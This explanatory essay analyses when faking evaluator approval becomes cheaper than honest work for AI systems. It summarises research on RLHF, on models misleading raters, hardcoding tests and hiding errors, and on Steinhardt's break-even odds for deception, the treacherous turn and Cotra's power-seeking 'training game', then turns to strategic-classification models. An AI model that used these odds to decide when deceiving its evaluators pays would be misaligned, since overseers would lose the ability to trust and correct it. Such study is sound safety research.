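# When faking approval becomes cheaper for an AI system than earning it

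## What earning and faking approval mean, and what "cheaper" means

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, get much of their behaviour from judgements of their work. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then give it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Researchers call this second phase reinforcement learning. The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges the work, such as a person, a model built to imitate people's ratings, a suite of software tests, or another AI system. Approval is the evaluator's favourable judgement, in whatever form training or selection uses it.

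One argument in AI safety is that a weak system can hardly win approval without doing the task, because it bluffs badly. For a stronger system, producing work that only looks right may be "cheaper" than doing the task well, at least when the work is hard to check. How far this is true depends on what "faking" and "cheaper" mean, and "cheaper" is often used in several senses at once.

### How training turns judgements into behaviour

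The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe it, developers collect people's evaluations of a set of outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those evaluations, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The reward model is there because asking a person about every attempt would cost too much. It usually learns from comparisons, in which a rater looks at two answers and picks the better one. It gives each answer a score r, fitted so that

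P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

With a one-point gap, raters should pick A about 73% of the time, and with a two-point gap, about 88%. Training then pushes up the language model's average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. People still supply judgements for recent systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers.

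Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Wen and colleagues distinguish three things: the actual correctness of an output, which experts without a time limit could establish; the rating that a hurried person gives it; and the reward model's imitation of that rating. Training optimizes only for the imitated rating. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method, includes the instructions given to contractors who compared video clips of simulated robots: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Such a rating can reflect only what the rater sees. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a case in which raters watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, and the raters could not tell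 this from a real grasp.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of this. The rater sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, and fills in the rest from prior beliefs. Standard RLHF then favours whatever behaviour the rater estimates to be most valuable. Suppose that behaviour isn't actually the best one, and that events fully determine what the rater sees. Then, compared with the best behaviour, the learned one must make the rater overestimate it more, sacrifice real value to look good, or both.

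An AI system can still fake approval when the raters are not human. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the alternatives. If an AI model does the rating, the calculation stays the same and the target becomes that model's approximation of human judgement, including its blind spots. Developers can also use a verifier, a tool that checks work against stated criteria, such as unit tests for code or a program that compares a final answer with the known solution. Persuasive writing does not affect a verifier's score, but a verifier can check only a few things. If it checks only the final answer, careful deduction and a guess with invented reasoning can get the same score.

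Wen and colleagues measured how far approval can rise without a matching rise in correctness. In a pilot study, people judging computer programs wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for such a judge. They then gave human evaluators ten minutes to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

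### Faking and its neighbours

A system earns approval when it gets a favourable judgement by doing what the evaluator wanted. It fakes approval when it gets a favourable judgement that the evaluator would not have given with full knowledge of the work. To tell which has happened, we can ask whether the evaluator would still approve, by the same standards, if it had the missing facts. For a test suite, supplying those facts means running the program on more inputs. For a reward model, it means consulting the kind of people whose ratings the model imitates.

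Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose, is a wider class than faking approval. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a video game that circled and hit the same targets repeatedly because the game awarded points for them. More facts about the boat's route would not lower its score, because the fault was in the rule, which already counted every hit. Whether an output is a fake can also depend on who is judging it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a list of small jobs, one of which was to summarise an article whose file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, found that it checked only format, and made up a summary. That summary is a plain reward hack when the format check is the judge, but a fake when the judge is a user who reads and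 accepts it.

Honest error is harder to separate from faking. Taken literally, the definition of faking covers any mistake the evaluator misses, since someone who knew of the mistake would have withheld approval. The two differ in why the system produces the output. A system that is simply wrong will keep making the same mistake under a sharper evaluator until somebody corrects it. A faked output is produced because the evaluator missed what was wrong with it, so training or selection kept it.

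In a question-answering experiment, Wen and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and gave evaluators three minutes for each. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training with a reward model built for that task. The trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were more convincing, and sometimes used cherry-picked or invented evidence.

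Lying is narrower than faking approval. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to someone, believes it is false, and intends the other person to believe it. Staying silent or misleading someone with a true statement is therefore not lying, though either can win approval that a fully informed evaluator would have withheld. A lie that the evaluator sees through is still a lie, but it doesn't count as faking approval.

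Under this definition, a system can fake approval without planning to. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for the score. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) imagines a machine that flips two coins to determine whether it trades on inside information and whether it admits this. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, but no part of it selects the concealment for its effect on anybody. Shkolnikov's example has no trainer, but if one kept whichever version of the machine drew the fewest complaints, the second coin would soon be weighted towards denial without the machine having any wish to deceive.

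Researchers disagree about whether to call this deception. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, as signals that induce false beliefs and so benefit the system, whatever its mental states. The definition that *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes from earlier work requires that the deceiver intentionally cause the other party's decision. Effects are enough to determine which behavior training rewards, since approval feeds into training either way. Intent matters more for predicting what a system will do. If a system prefers a false report because of the advantage of misleading someone, which Shkolnikov proposes to test for, it may adapt when the evaluator changes, whereas a system with only a fixed bias toward false reports will not.

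### Four test cases

When an AI system gives a correct answer with attractive formatting, and the rater simply accepts or rejects it, the approval is earned and the formatting is harmless. But training often relies on comparisons between answers. If the formatting leads the rater to prefer this answer to a plainer, more thorough one that they would have chosen with time to read both properly, the approval is faked even though the answer is correct. If the rater just likes headings, they would make the same choice with full knowledge, so the approval isn't faked. Whether polish (features of presentation that raise approval without making the work more correct or useful) fakes approval therefore depends on what the rater took it as a sign of. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists formatting and an authoritative tone among the features that optimisation against human ratings targets.

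Suppose an AI system guesses an answer, states it confidently, and happens to be right. This satisfies an evaluator who wanted only the right answer, but one who took the confidence as information would mark the answer down on learning that the system was guessing. Philosophers discuss a closely related case from a story by Sartre. A prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. His statement was still a lie on the traditional definition of lying, even though it was true.

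For training, the habit of making unsupported claims matters more than any single lucky guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a small model, Llama-3-8b, as a shopping assistant before and after training for user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. The researchers also estimated the model's own beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. Some of the unsupported claims could well be true of the product, but the habit is still faking because the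 customer's satisfaction depends on knowledge the assistant does not have.

An AI system's report can be true and still leave out a failed test. Approval of such a report is faked if the evaluator would have sent the work back on hearing of the failure, but not if everyone knew the test was broken. Lang and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which an assistant installs two pieces of software and can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If it does, the log looks clean even though the second installation failed. A later section covers such omissions.

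*RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of test material drawn from eleven datasets, includes an example in which the task is to write a program that groups documents by similarity. The submitted program contains the expected group numbers for the known test documents but no method for grouping others, so it passes the tests and fails on new documents. Its author has stated nothing false, but the approval was faked because the program doesn't meet the standard it seemed to meet. A client who had asked only for a program that passes those tests would have no complaint. *RH-Detect* classifies the example as "evaluation gaming" and reserves "deception" for cases where a model conceals what it did or how it got its result. Concealment isn't needed here, because a program with its code in plain view can still be a fake if nobody reads it.

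### Three meanings of "cheaper"

For a given kind of task, the crossover is the point at which faking starts to bring more expected approval, net of cost, than honest work. A system can be past the crossover for market research but far from it for arithmetic. "Cost" needs care here, because a fake can be cheap in at least three ways.

Faking approval can take less text, time or computation than earning it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) base a detection method on the assumption that a model exploits a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the task. They cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, force an answer, and record how early the answer would have won the reward. Models that cheat reach a rewarded answer earlier in their reasoning.

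Yet the same experiments show that this saving may matter little. In one set-up the verifier wrongly accepted any negative number, and models learned to write out a normal-looking solution and put a minus sign on the result. They didn't need the reasoning to pass but produced it anyway, so its length did not distinguish cheating models from honest ones. The reward was 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a shorter solution earned nothing extra. Resource use affects what a system learns only where something discourages or restricts it, such as a length penalty or a time limit.

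A fake can also be cheap because the expected loss from being caught is small. That loss is the chance of detection times the resulting penalty, and it depends on the evaluator at least as much as on the system. Lang and colleagues' installation example shows how it can vary while effort stays the same. Discarding the error messages always takes the same few keystrokes, but whether this benefits the assistant depends partly on how strongly the rater suspects a hidden failure when no message about the second program appears. In their simulations, the assistant switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at the level of suspicion their calculation predicted.

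Finally, a fake can be easy to find and reinforce during training. Training of this kind strengthens behaviour that the model has already produced, so a fake that would earn a high reward but never appears among the attempts will not be learned. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the rate of exploiting flawed specifications rose by between 32% and 170%. Part of the reason may be greater ability, since in some of the more complicated settings the earlier models could not get far enough to use the exploit. The rise alone does not show whether training made the exploits more attractive or only made the models able to carry them out.

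Writers easily mix up these meanings. The survey by Wang and colleagues explains that training pushes models into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores there are "computationally cheaper". The phrase refers to resources, but the survey uses it to support a claim about what training will find, and it leaves out detection. A fake may need half the text of an honest answer, but evaluators may still usually catch it, or the model may never find it.

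The three also enter the crossover differently. When the penalty for being caught is a bad score, "expected approval" already includes the risk of being caught. Resources count to the extent that somebody charges for them. Ease of learning determines whether and how soon a system past the crossover begins to fake, but it is not part of the comparison.

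## The argument for a crossover, and the odds at which a fake pays

The case for expecting a crossover rests on five premises.

1. Approval follows appearance. An evaluator judges what reaches it, such as a report, a log file or a set of test results.
2. On some tasks, a system can produce the appearance of good work without the substance.
3. Skill at producing that appearance grows with capability.
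4. Getting caught costs approval.
5. Training favours whatever wins more approval.

Evaluators catch most of a weak system's fakes, so the system gets more approval by working honestly. As it becomes more capable, evaluators miss more of its fakes. Once they miss enough, faking brings more approval on average than honest work, and training begins to reinforce faking on that kind of task.

Some of this argument is close to true by definition. An evaluator can't respond to facts it doesn't have, so its approval has to depend on how the work appears. A fake, by definition, also carries some penalty if it is caught. The size of that penalty is an empirical question, and the timing of the crossover depends on it. The training algorithm favours whatever wins approval, but it is less certain that a system will end up behaving that way, because training runs for a limited time and reinforces only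 what the system happens to try.

AI systems can clearly make bad work look good on some tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding test cases and downplaying problems among the things current systems routinely do to score well. It is still unclear how much important work can be faked this way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments without deliberate sabotage, though it does not document a case of this happening.

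The premise about growing skill needs the most support, and it is too weak for the conclusion as it stands, because a more capable system also does better honest work and its evaluators may have better tools. The conclusion requires that a growing share of fakes get past the evaluators of the day. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave reasons in 2023 to expect this. More feedback data would teach models where human raters have blind spots, and longer conversations would let them tailor their answers to one person. Systems that can act on the internet could also change what the evaluator sees. For instance, a model that gets credit for citing outside sources might create fake accounts, post its answer on a forum and link to the post.

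### Steinhardt's calculation

Steinhardt also worked out when a fake would start to pay. Suppose that evaluators rate outputs from 1 to 7 and typically give honest work a 6. A deceptive output gets 6.5 if they miss the deception and 1 if they catch it. Call these ratings h for honest work, u for an uncaught fake and c for a caught one, and let p be the chance that a fake goes uncaught. The average rating from faking is then

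p × u + (1 − p) × c.

Faking pays when this is greater than h. Subtracting c from both sides gives p × (u − c) > h − c, so the break-even success rate is

p* = (h − c) / (u − c) = (6 − 1) / (6.5 − 1) = 5 / 5.5 ≈ 91%.

The same result can be put as betting odds. A system that fakes risks 5 points to gain half a point, so it needs ten successes for every failure just to match honest work. Changing the ratings changes the odds:

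| Honest work (h) | Uncaught fake (u) | Caught fake (c) | Break-even success rate (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 6.5 | 3 | 86% |
| 6 | 6.5 | −10 | 97% |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 83% |
| 6 | 6.1 | 1 | 98% |

A rating of −10 is off the original scale, so a developer would have to add it as a separate penalty. Those 11 extra points of punishment raise the break-even rate by only about six percentage points. But evaluators would then need to catch only one fake in 33 to deter faking, compared with one in 11 under Steinhardt's numbers. Evaluators who catch one in 20 would deter faking under the harsher penalty but not under the original one.

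The extra rating a successful fake earns matters as much as the penalty for getting caught. If an uncaught fake earns 6.1 instead of 6.5, only slightly more than honest work, faking has to succeed 98% of the time. If an uncaught fake earns no more than honest work, faking can only tie with honest work, even if it always succeeds. The required success rate drops when honest work gets poor ratings, as it may on very hard tasks.

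### Why deception might appear suddenly

Steinhardt meant the calculation for what he called stark deception, which is behaviour that, once recognised, nobody could put down to a mistake or general agreeableness. It includes creating fake forum accounts but not flattery. He expected human raters to punish it severely, so that models would avoid it until they could consistently escape detection. A model would never use fakes that succeed 90% of the time but would always use them at 92%, so a small gain in skill would completely change its behaviour. Developers tracking how often a model deceived people would see nothing unusual before the change, and afterwards they would miss more than nine fakes in ten.

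He saw this as one case of a general pattern, in which a complicated strategy overtakes a simple one once a model is capable enough to carry it out. One of his examples was writing out reasoning step by step, which made small models worse at solving problems because they confused themselves, but helped larger ones.

Steinhardt added that the real change would be less abrupt, because some inputs are easier to fake than others. For example, a model's success rates might be spread evenly over a range of 20 percentage points. With an average of 80%, they would run from 70% to 90%, and faking would be worthwhile on none of its tasks. With an average of 85%, faking would be worthwhile on about a fifth of them, and with an average of 90%, on about 45%, so the change would be gradual but still steep.

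This smoothing depends on whether the model can tell which inputs are easy to fake. If it cannot, it can only follow its overall average, and the jump returns.

It is also unclear how a model gets good enough to cross the threshold. If training punishes every clumsy attempt, the model gets little practice at deceiving. The skill would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from reading about people, or from honest work that teaches the model what evaluators accept. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe something like the second route in two models that they trained on programming problems. For roughly the first ten training steps, the models tried to cheat and failed. They then mostly solved the problems legitimately until about step 25, when a different way of cheating began to succeed and came to dominate. The pattern held in five repeated runs for each model. Wu and Tang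 suggest that the legitimate phase had improved the models' grasp of what would pass.

Once a model has found a way to cheat, it can also quickly come to cheat most of the time. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some models that had been through a preliminary round of fine-tuning learned the exploit within 100 training steps, and their rate of reward hacking rose from almost zero to peaks of 80–90%. Only two of the eight models without that fine-tuning learned to exploit the reward.

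Both experiments show a fast change during training, whereas Steinhardt's prediction was about growing capability. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), is more relevant because it compared models of different sizes, using agents that were given a flawed measure of success. Larger models scored higher on the flawed measure and lower on the true one, and true performance sometimes dropped suddenly. But these agents exploited a badly written reward and had no evaluator to deceive, so the result concerns reward hacking in general. A sharp capability threshold for faking in particular is still mostly a theoretical prediction, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a recent formal treatment, presents it as a conjecture.

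A sudden change can still be predictable. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when detectable reward hacking begins in models learning to code. The starting point varied considerably between training recipes, and even between repeated runs, and the initial rate of hacking was not enough to determine it. But a simulator fitted to a few smaller runs predicted the median starting point for new recipes with a relative error of 11.3%.

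### What the break-even rule leaves out

Steinhardt's comparison involves only ratings, but training may also penalize length or computing time. If a fake incurs half a rating point less in penalties than honest work, the break-even rate drops from 91% to 82%, because the fake can average half a point lower in ratings and still match honest work overall. If the fake instead incurs half a point more, as an elaborate forgery might, the break-even rate rises to 100% and faking never comes out ahead.

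The rule also treats each output as a separate bet. A person who catches a contractor inventing results will probably trust that contractor less afterward. If getting caught also took one point off each of the next ten ratings, the effective rating for a caught fake would be −9, and p* would be about 97%. Ordinary training may not work this way, because raters often don't know which version of a model wrote an output or what it did before. Even if raters do lose trust, this affects what the model learns only if training counts the lower later ratings against the original fake.

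Detection can be correlated as well. Suppose a system uses the same trick on 20 tasks, and each fake has a 95% chance of going uncaught. Each fake alone is past the break-even point. But if catching one leads the evaluator to re-examine and mark down all 20, the system succeeds only if none are caught, which happens about 36% of the time. For that figure to reach 91%, each fake would have to go uncaught 99.5% of the time. Correlation can also help the system, since a trick that exploits a fixed blind spot may work every time. A success rate of 80% across many tricks could include a few that never fail, and training would tend to settle on those.

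Finally, the rule does not account for a system that is honest for its own sake. One way to include reluctance to deceive is to subtract a penalty from the value of faking. With Steinhardt's ratings, a penalty of more than half a point would outweigh the entire gain from a successful fake, even if there were no risk of being caught. Steinhardt gave a reason to expect some reluctance early on, since the text that models first learn from contains more about truthfulness and politeness than about how to overtly deceive a particular person. He expected further training on human feedback to weaken honesty's early advantage. It is unclear how much reluctance would survive training that keeps rewarding deception, although a system that never tries a fake is never rewarded for one.

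### Earlier statements of the argument

The idea that a system might behave well only while it is weak is older than the current methods of training language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the change in behavior a "treacherous turn" and summarized it as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". In one of his examples, an AI system's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by behaving roughly as intended, giving helpful answers and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If the sponsor could still resist, the system might hide the idea and carry on being pleasant.

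Bostrom's system has a goal of its own and may be waiting for the right time to act on it. Steinhardt's model needs no such goal or waiting, because the ratings are enough to shift behaviour from earning approval to faking it. After the threshold is crossed, Steinhardt's evaluators remain in charge and can give the next fake a worse rating, whereas Bostrom's system acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Implanting the electrodes is also more a reward hack than a fake, because the sponsor really would be happy.

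In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) distinguished goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder to measure, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano argued that machine learning widens this gap by searching a huge number of strategies for whatever improves the measurable result. He expected a gradual decline, possibly without any moment at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. This part of his account includes no tipping point and no penalty for getting caught.

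Christiano's second scenario, which is closer to Steinhardt's, concerns systems that seek influence and perform well in training because good performance gets them more of it. He found some reassurance in the way training modifies strategies that already work, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour while its influence-seeking was still too unsophisticated to score well. But he thought training would eventually reach systems that were sophisticated enough. He also described a rapid transition, though with a different trigger. Society would have become too dependent on automated systems to recover if many of them failed together.

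The most direct forerunner is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagined a powerful model called Alex that learns from human feedback on many kinds of task and understands how its training works. Alex would "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly going against its trainers' intentions whenever that earned more reward. In one example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. In Steinhardt's formula, h is low here because the evaluators are wrong, so even a lie that didn't reliably work could earn more reward than the truth.

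Cotra compared whole strategies instead of single outputs. A model that is always honest can at best tie with one that is honest except where it sees that deceit would score higher, and they tie only if training contains no such situation. Faking therefore requires much less skill than a single average threshold suggests, because a capable model benefits from the second strategy even if its fakes are safe on only a few inputs. Some people had suggested to Cotra that training might favour honest strategies anyway, perhaps because they are simpler or more natural. Cotra thought it risky to assume that training powerful enough to produce a transformative system would fail to find a strategy that consistently scored better.

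In the same essay, Cotra applied this reasoning about odds to seizing power, which Alex would attempt once its chance of success was high enough. This differs from gambling on a single rating because success would end the evaluators' ability to punish Alex for anything.

### If getting caught costs little

The 91% figure depends on raters giving a caught fake the lowest possible score, and many real scoring systems don't allow so large a penalty. In a comparison between two answers, a rater who discovers an invented source can only choose the other answer, just as they might if the first were merely dull. The fabricated answer may get a lower fitted score if it loses to nearly everything, but no rater has recorded that it was dishonest.

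Pass-or-fail scoring is even more lenient. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model that doesn't know the answer gets 0 for admitting it, 0 for a wrong guess and 1 for a lucky one. With h = 0, c = 0 and u = 1, the break-even rate is zero, so a bluff with any chance of success is worth trying. The paper proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Putting that penalty into Steinhardt's formula gives p* = t. A deduction of 9 points, for example, makes guessing worthwhile only above 90% confidence. The calculation is the same even though a bluff here usually succeeds by being right rather than by escaping notice.

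Pass-or-fail scoring encourages faking only in some cases. If a system can reliably do the task, honest work already gets full marks and faking gains nothing. If its honest attempts pass only some of the time, faking raises its expected score when fakes pass more often than honest attempts do. The size of the penalty also matters. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that strong penalties cut cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5% in a coding model whose instructions permitted shortcuts. Weak penalties left much of the cheating in place because a detected cheat could still outscore an honest failure.

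Light punishment therefore lets less capable systems reach the crossover, but it also makes the change easier to notice. If a caught fake still gets 5 out of 7, the break-even rate falls to 67%. Faking then starts to pay while evaluators are still catching about a third of the fakes, so they have plenty of examples to learn from. Severe punishment delays the crossover, but evaluators rarely catch the fakes of a system that gets past it. Cotra had a similar worry about punishing failed attempts to seize power, which she expected to make Alex more patient.

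The objection therefore weakens the prediction of a sudden change more than the prediction of a crossover. Where the penalty for getting caught is small, the model implies that crude fakes will appear early and gradually become more common, which fits the hardcoded tests and played-down problems that Redwood Research describes in current systems. Steinhardt's long honest period followed by a jump would apply only to deception that evaluators punish severely.

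## Models of agents who can either improve or game a test

Steinhardt takes the ratings as given and calculates when faking is the better strategy. An evaluator can instead look for a scoring rule that makes honest work the better strategy. Computer scientists have mostly studied this problem for people, such as loan applicants, job seekers and students.

Models of this kind are usually called strategic classification. An evaluator publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people based on things it can measure, such as a credit score. People see the rule and decide whether to change their measurements, which takes effort or money. Early models treated every such change as gaming, which fits a spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter but fits a borrower less well. A borrower might open extra credit lines, which raises the score without making repayment more likely, or pay off expensive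 debts, which raises the score and makes repayment more likely. A lender who knew everything would still refuse the borrower who only opened credit lines, so gaming in these models corresponds to faking approval. Later models let people improve as well as game. A rule whose result nobody could influence would end the gaming, but it would also remove the reward for improving.

### Studying, cheating and copying

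In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) worked out when a rule can favour improvement. In their main example, a teacher bases grades on a test and homework. A student can raise both scores by studying, raise only the test score by cheating on the test, or raise only the homework score by looking up the answers. The teacher sees the two scores but not how the student spent the time.

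An hour of study adds a2T marks to the test and a2W marks to the homework. An hour of cheating adds a1T marks to the test, and an hour of copying adds a3W marks to the homework.

Now suppose the student gives up one hour of study. Restoring the test score takes a2T/a1T hours of cheating, and restoring the homework score takes a2W/a3W hours of copying. If these add up to less than an hour, the student has the same two scores and some time left over, which can go into raising them further. Under any rule that rewards higher scores, the student then gets a better grade by not studying. So a grading rule can make studying the best choice only if

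a2T/a1T + a2W/a3W ≥ 1.

When this condition holds, a suitable rule exists. If every hour adds a fixed number of marks, the teacher can weight the test by 1/a1T and the homework by 1/a3W. An hour of either kind of cheating then adds 1 to the weighted grade, and an hour of study adds the sum on the left of the condition.

Suppose that an hour of study adds 2 marks to each score. The outcome then depends on how much an hour of cheating or copying adds:

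| Marks per hour from cheating or copying | Hours of cheating and copying that replace an hour of study | Weight on the test that makes studying best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | between one third and two thirds |
| 4 | 1.00 | exactly half, and only as a tie |
| 5 | 0.80 | none |

In the first row, cheating beats studying on each item, by 3 marks to 2, so a teacher who graded only the test would get only cheating. If the items have equal weights, an hour of study adds 2 marks to the average and an hour of cheating adds only 1.5, because studying raises both scores. In the last row, 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying produce the same scores as an hour of study, in 12 fewer minutes. Even an unusual grading rule, such as one that marked students down for suspiciously high scores, could not make studying strictly better here, because the teacher would see identical scores.

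The teacher can get out of the last row without stopping both kinds of cheating. If an invigilator reduced the gain from test cheating from 5 marks an hour to 3, the sum would rise to 0.67 + 0.40 = 1.07. Studying could then beat both kinds of cheating, even if copying homework still earned 5 marks an hour. But the teacher would have little room for error, since the test would need to carry between 60% and 67% of the grade.

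More graded items also help, as long as each needs its own form of cheating. With five such items, studying could remain worthwhile until cheating earned 10 marks an hour. Adding items doesn't help against a trick that works on all of them at once. A student who could break into the gradebook and add 3 marks to every score for each hour of work would never need to study, whatever the weights.

### When other effort can replace honest effort

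Kleinberg and Raghavan generalise the classroom example to any number of activities and measurements. They define the *substitutability* of an activity as the least total effort, in any mix of activities, that could replace one unit of it without lowering any measurement. It can't exceed 1, because an activity can always replace itself. In the last row of the table, the substitutability of studying is 0.8.

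They prove that if the figure is below 1, nobody will put any effort into the activity under any *monotone* rule, meaning one in which higher measurements never lower the result and raising at least one of them always helps. If the figure is exactly 1, some weighted sum of the measurements makes the activity a best choice. So if no weighted sum encourages an activity, no other monotone rule will. The result holds however much effort people have available, and even if each further hour adds fewer marks than the last. Both affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

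The theorem also applies to combinations of activities, which can be less efficient than honest work. When cheating and copying each earn 3 marks an hour, half an hour of each adds 1.5 marks to both scores, but 45 minutes of study does the same. No monotone rule would therefore lead a student to do both, though a badly weighted rule could still lead the student to do one of them.

Economists have long studied employers who cannot see what their employees do, including in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, discussed in a later section. Kleinberg and Raghavan's version assumes that the student and the teacher both know how the scores respond to each activity. The student needs this knowledge to choose well, and the teacher needs it to set the weights.

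### Gaming just below the bar

In the classroom example, an hour of cheating always adds the same marks, and every extra mark is worth having. Many real judgements are pass-or-fail, and people cannot be sure how much their efforts will raise their score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models both features. Applicants pass if their score reaches a bar, and those below it can game, improve or do nothing. Gaming takes less effort, but improving is more likely to raise the score by any given amount.

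If passing is worth 1, the value of each option is the chance that it gets the applicant over the bar, minus its cost. An applicant is indifferent between gaming and improving when

chance of passing by improving − chance of passing by gaming = cost of improving − cost of gaming.

Suppose, for example, that gaming costs 0.1 and adds 0 to 20 points, with every amount equally likely, while improving costs 0.3 and adds 10 to 30 points.

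| Points below the bar | Chance gaming passes | Chance improving passes | Value of gaming | Value of improving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.70 | Game |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | Either |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.70 | Improve |
| 20 | 0% | 50% | −0.10 | 0.20 | Improve |
| 26 | 0% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.10 | Do nothing |

Applicants just below the bar game the test, because they need only a small boost and gaming will probably supply it. For those further below, improvement's greater reliability outweighs the extra 0.2 it requires. For applicants more than 24 points below the bar, neither method is worth trying.

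The condition is a version of the break-even success rate from the previous section. For someone 10 points below the bar, improving always works but takes 0.2 more effort than gaming, so gaming would have to succeed 80% of the time to match it. At 20 points below, improving works only half the time, and gaming would have to succeed 30% of the time. Failed gaming carries no penalty here beyond the wasted effort. If each failed attempt also carried a penalty equal to the value of passing, only applicants within 2 points of the bar would game, rather than those within 4.

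Alhanouti and Naghizadeh suggest a parallel with reports that students who cheat tend to have higher grades. This is weak support for the model, since cheating may have raised those grades.

Raising the bar can lead some applicants to improve instead of gaming the test. If it goes up by 5 points, an applicant who was 2 points short is now 7 short. Gaming would succeed only 65% of the time and be worth 0.55, so the applicant does better to improve. But someone who was 3 points above the old bar, and had no need to do anything, is now 2 points short and will game. Someone who was 20 points short is now 25 short and will give up. The higher bar adds improvers who were between 4 points below the old bar and 1 point above it, and loses those who were between 19 and 24 points below it. Whether more people improve overall depends on the size of each group.

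Alhanouti and Naghizadeh compare an evaluator that anticipates how people will respond to its bar with one that does not. Under several assumptions about how scores are distributed and how far gaming and improvement can each move them, the first evaluator sets a higher bar. Unqualified applicants then game less and improve more, although more of the qualified ones have to game to get in. When Alhanouti and Naghizadeh relax some of these assumptions and most applicants are unqualified, fewer unqualified applicants improve under the first evaluator than under the second, because it has to raise the bar so far to keep gamers out that fewer of them can reach it honestly.

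They also ran simulations based on American credit-score statistics. The lender that anticipated responses drew more improvement from unqualified applicants and less gaming, except in groups where fewer than about a quarter of applicants were qualified, where gaming rose slightly. The simulated applicants behaved as the model assumes, so these runs show what the model implies for realistic score distributions, not whether real borrowers would respond the same way.

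A stricter bar does not lead more people to improve if the cost of improving is too high. With the boosts in the table, once that cost exceeds 0.6, gaming is the better choice at every distance from the bar where either is worth trying, so moving the bar changes only who games. Some combinations of costs and boosts also produce an intermediate pattern. People far below the bar game because the cost is low, even though they are unlikely to pass, while those in the middle improve and those nearest the bar game.

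### Dropping the criteria that people game

An evaluator may be able to choose which of several routes to qualification to accept. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice. In the paper's model, each person takes the accepted route that requires the least effort, if one is within their reach. The same route can involve real improvement for one person and gaming for another.

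Suppose a college will award a diploma for an exam, a portfolio or a work placement. The table gives the cost of each route to two students, both of whom value the diploma at more than 5:

| Route | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | 2, by gaming | 2, by learning |
| Portfolio | 3, by learning | 3, by gaming |
| Placement | 4, by learning | 5, by learning |

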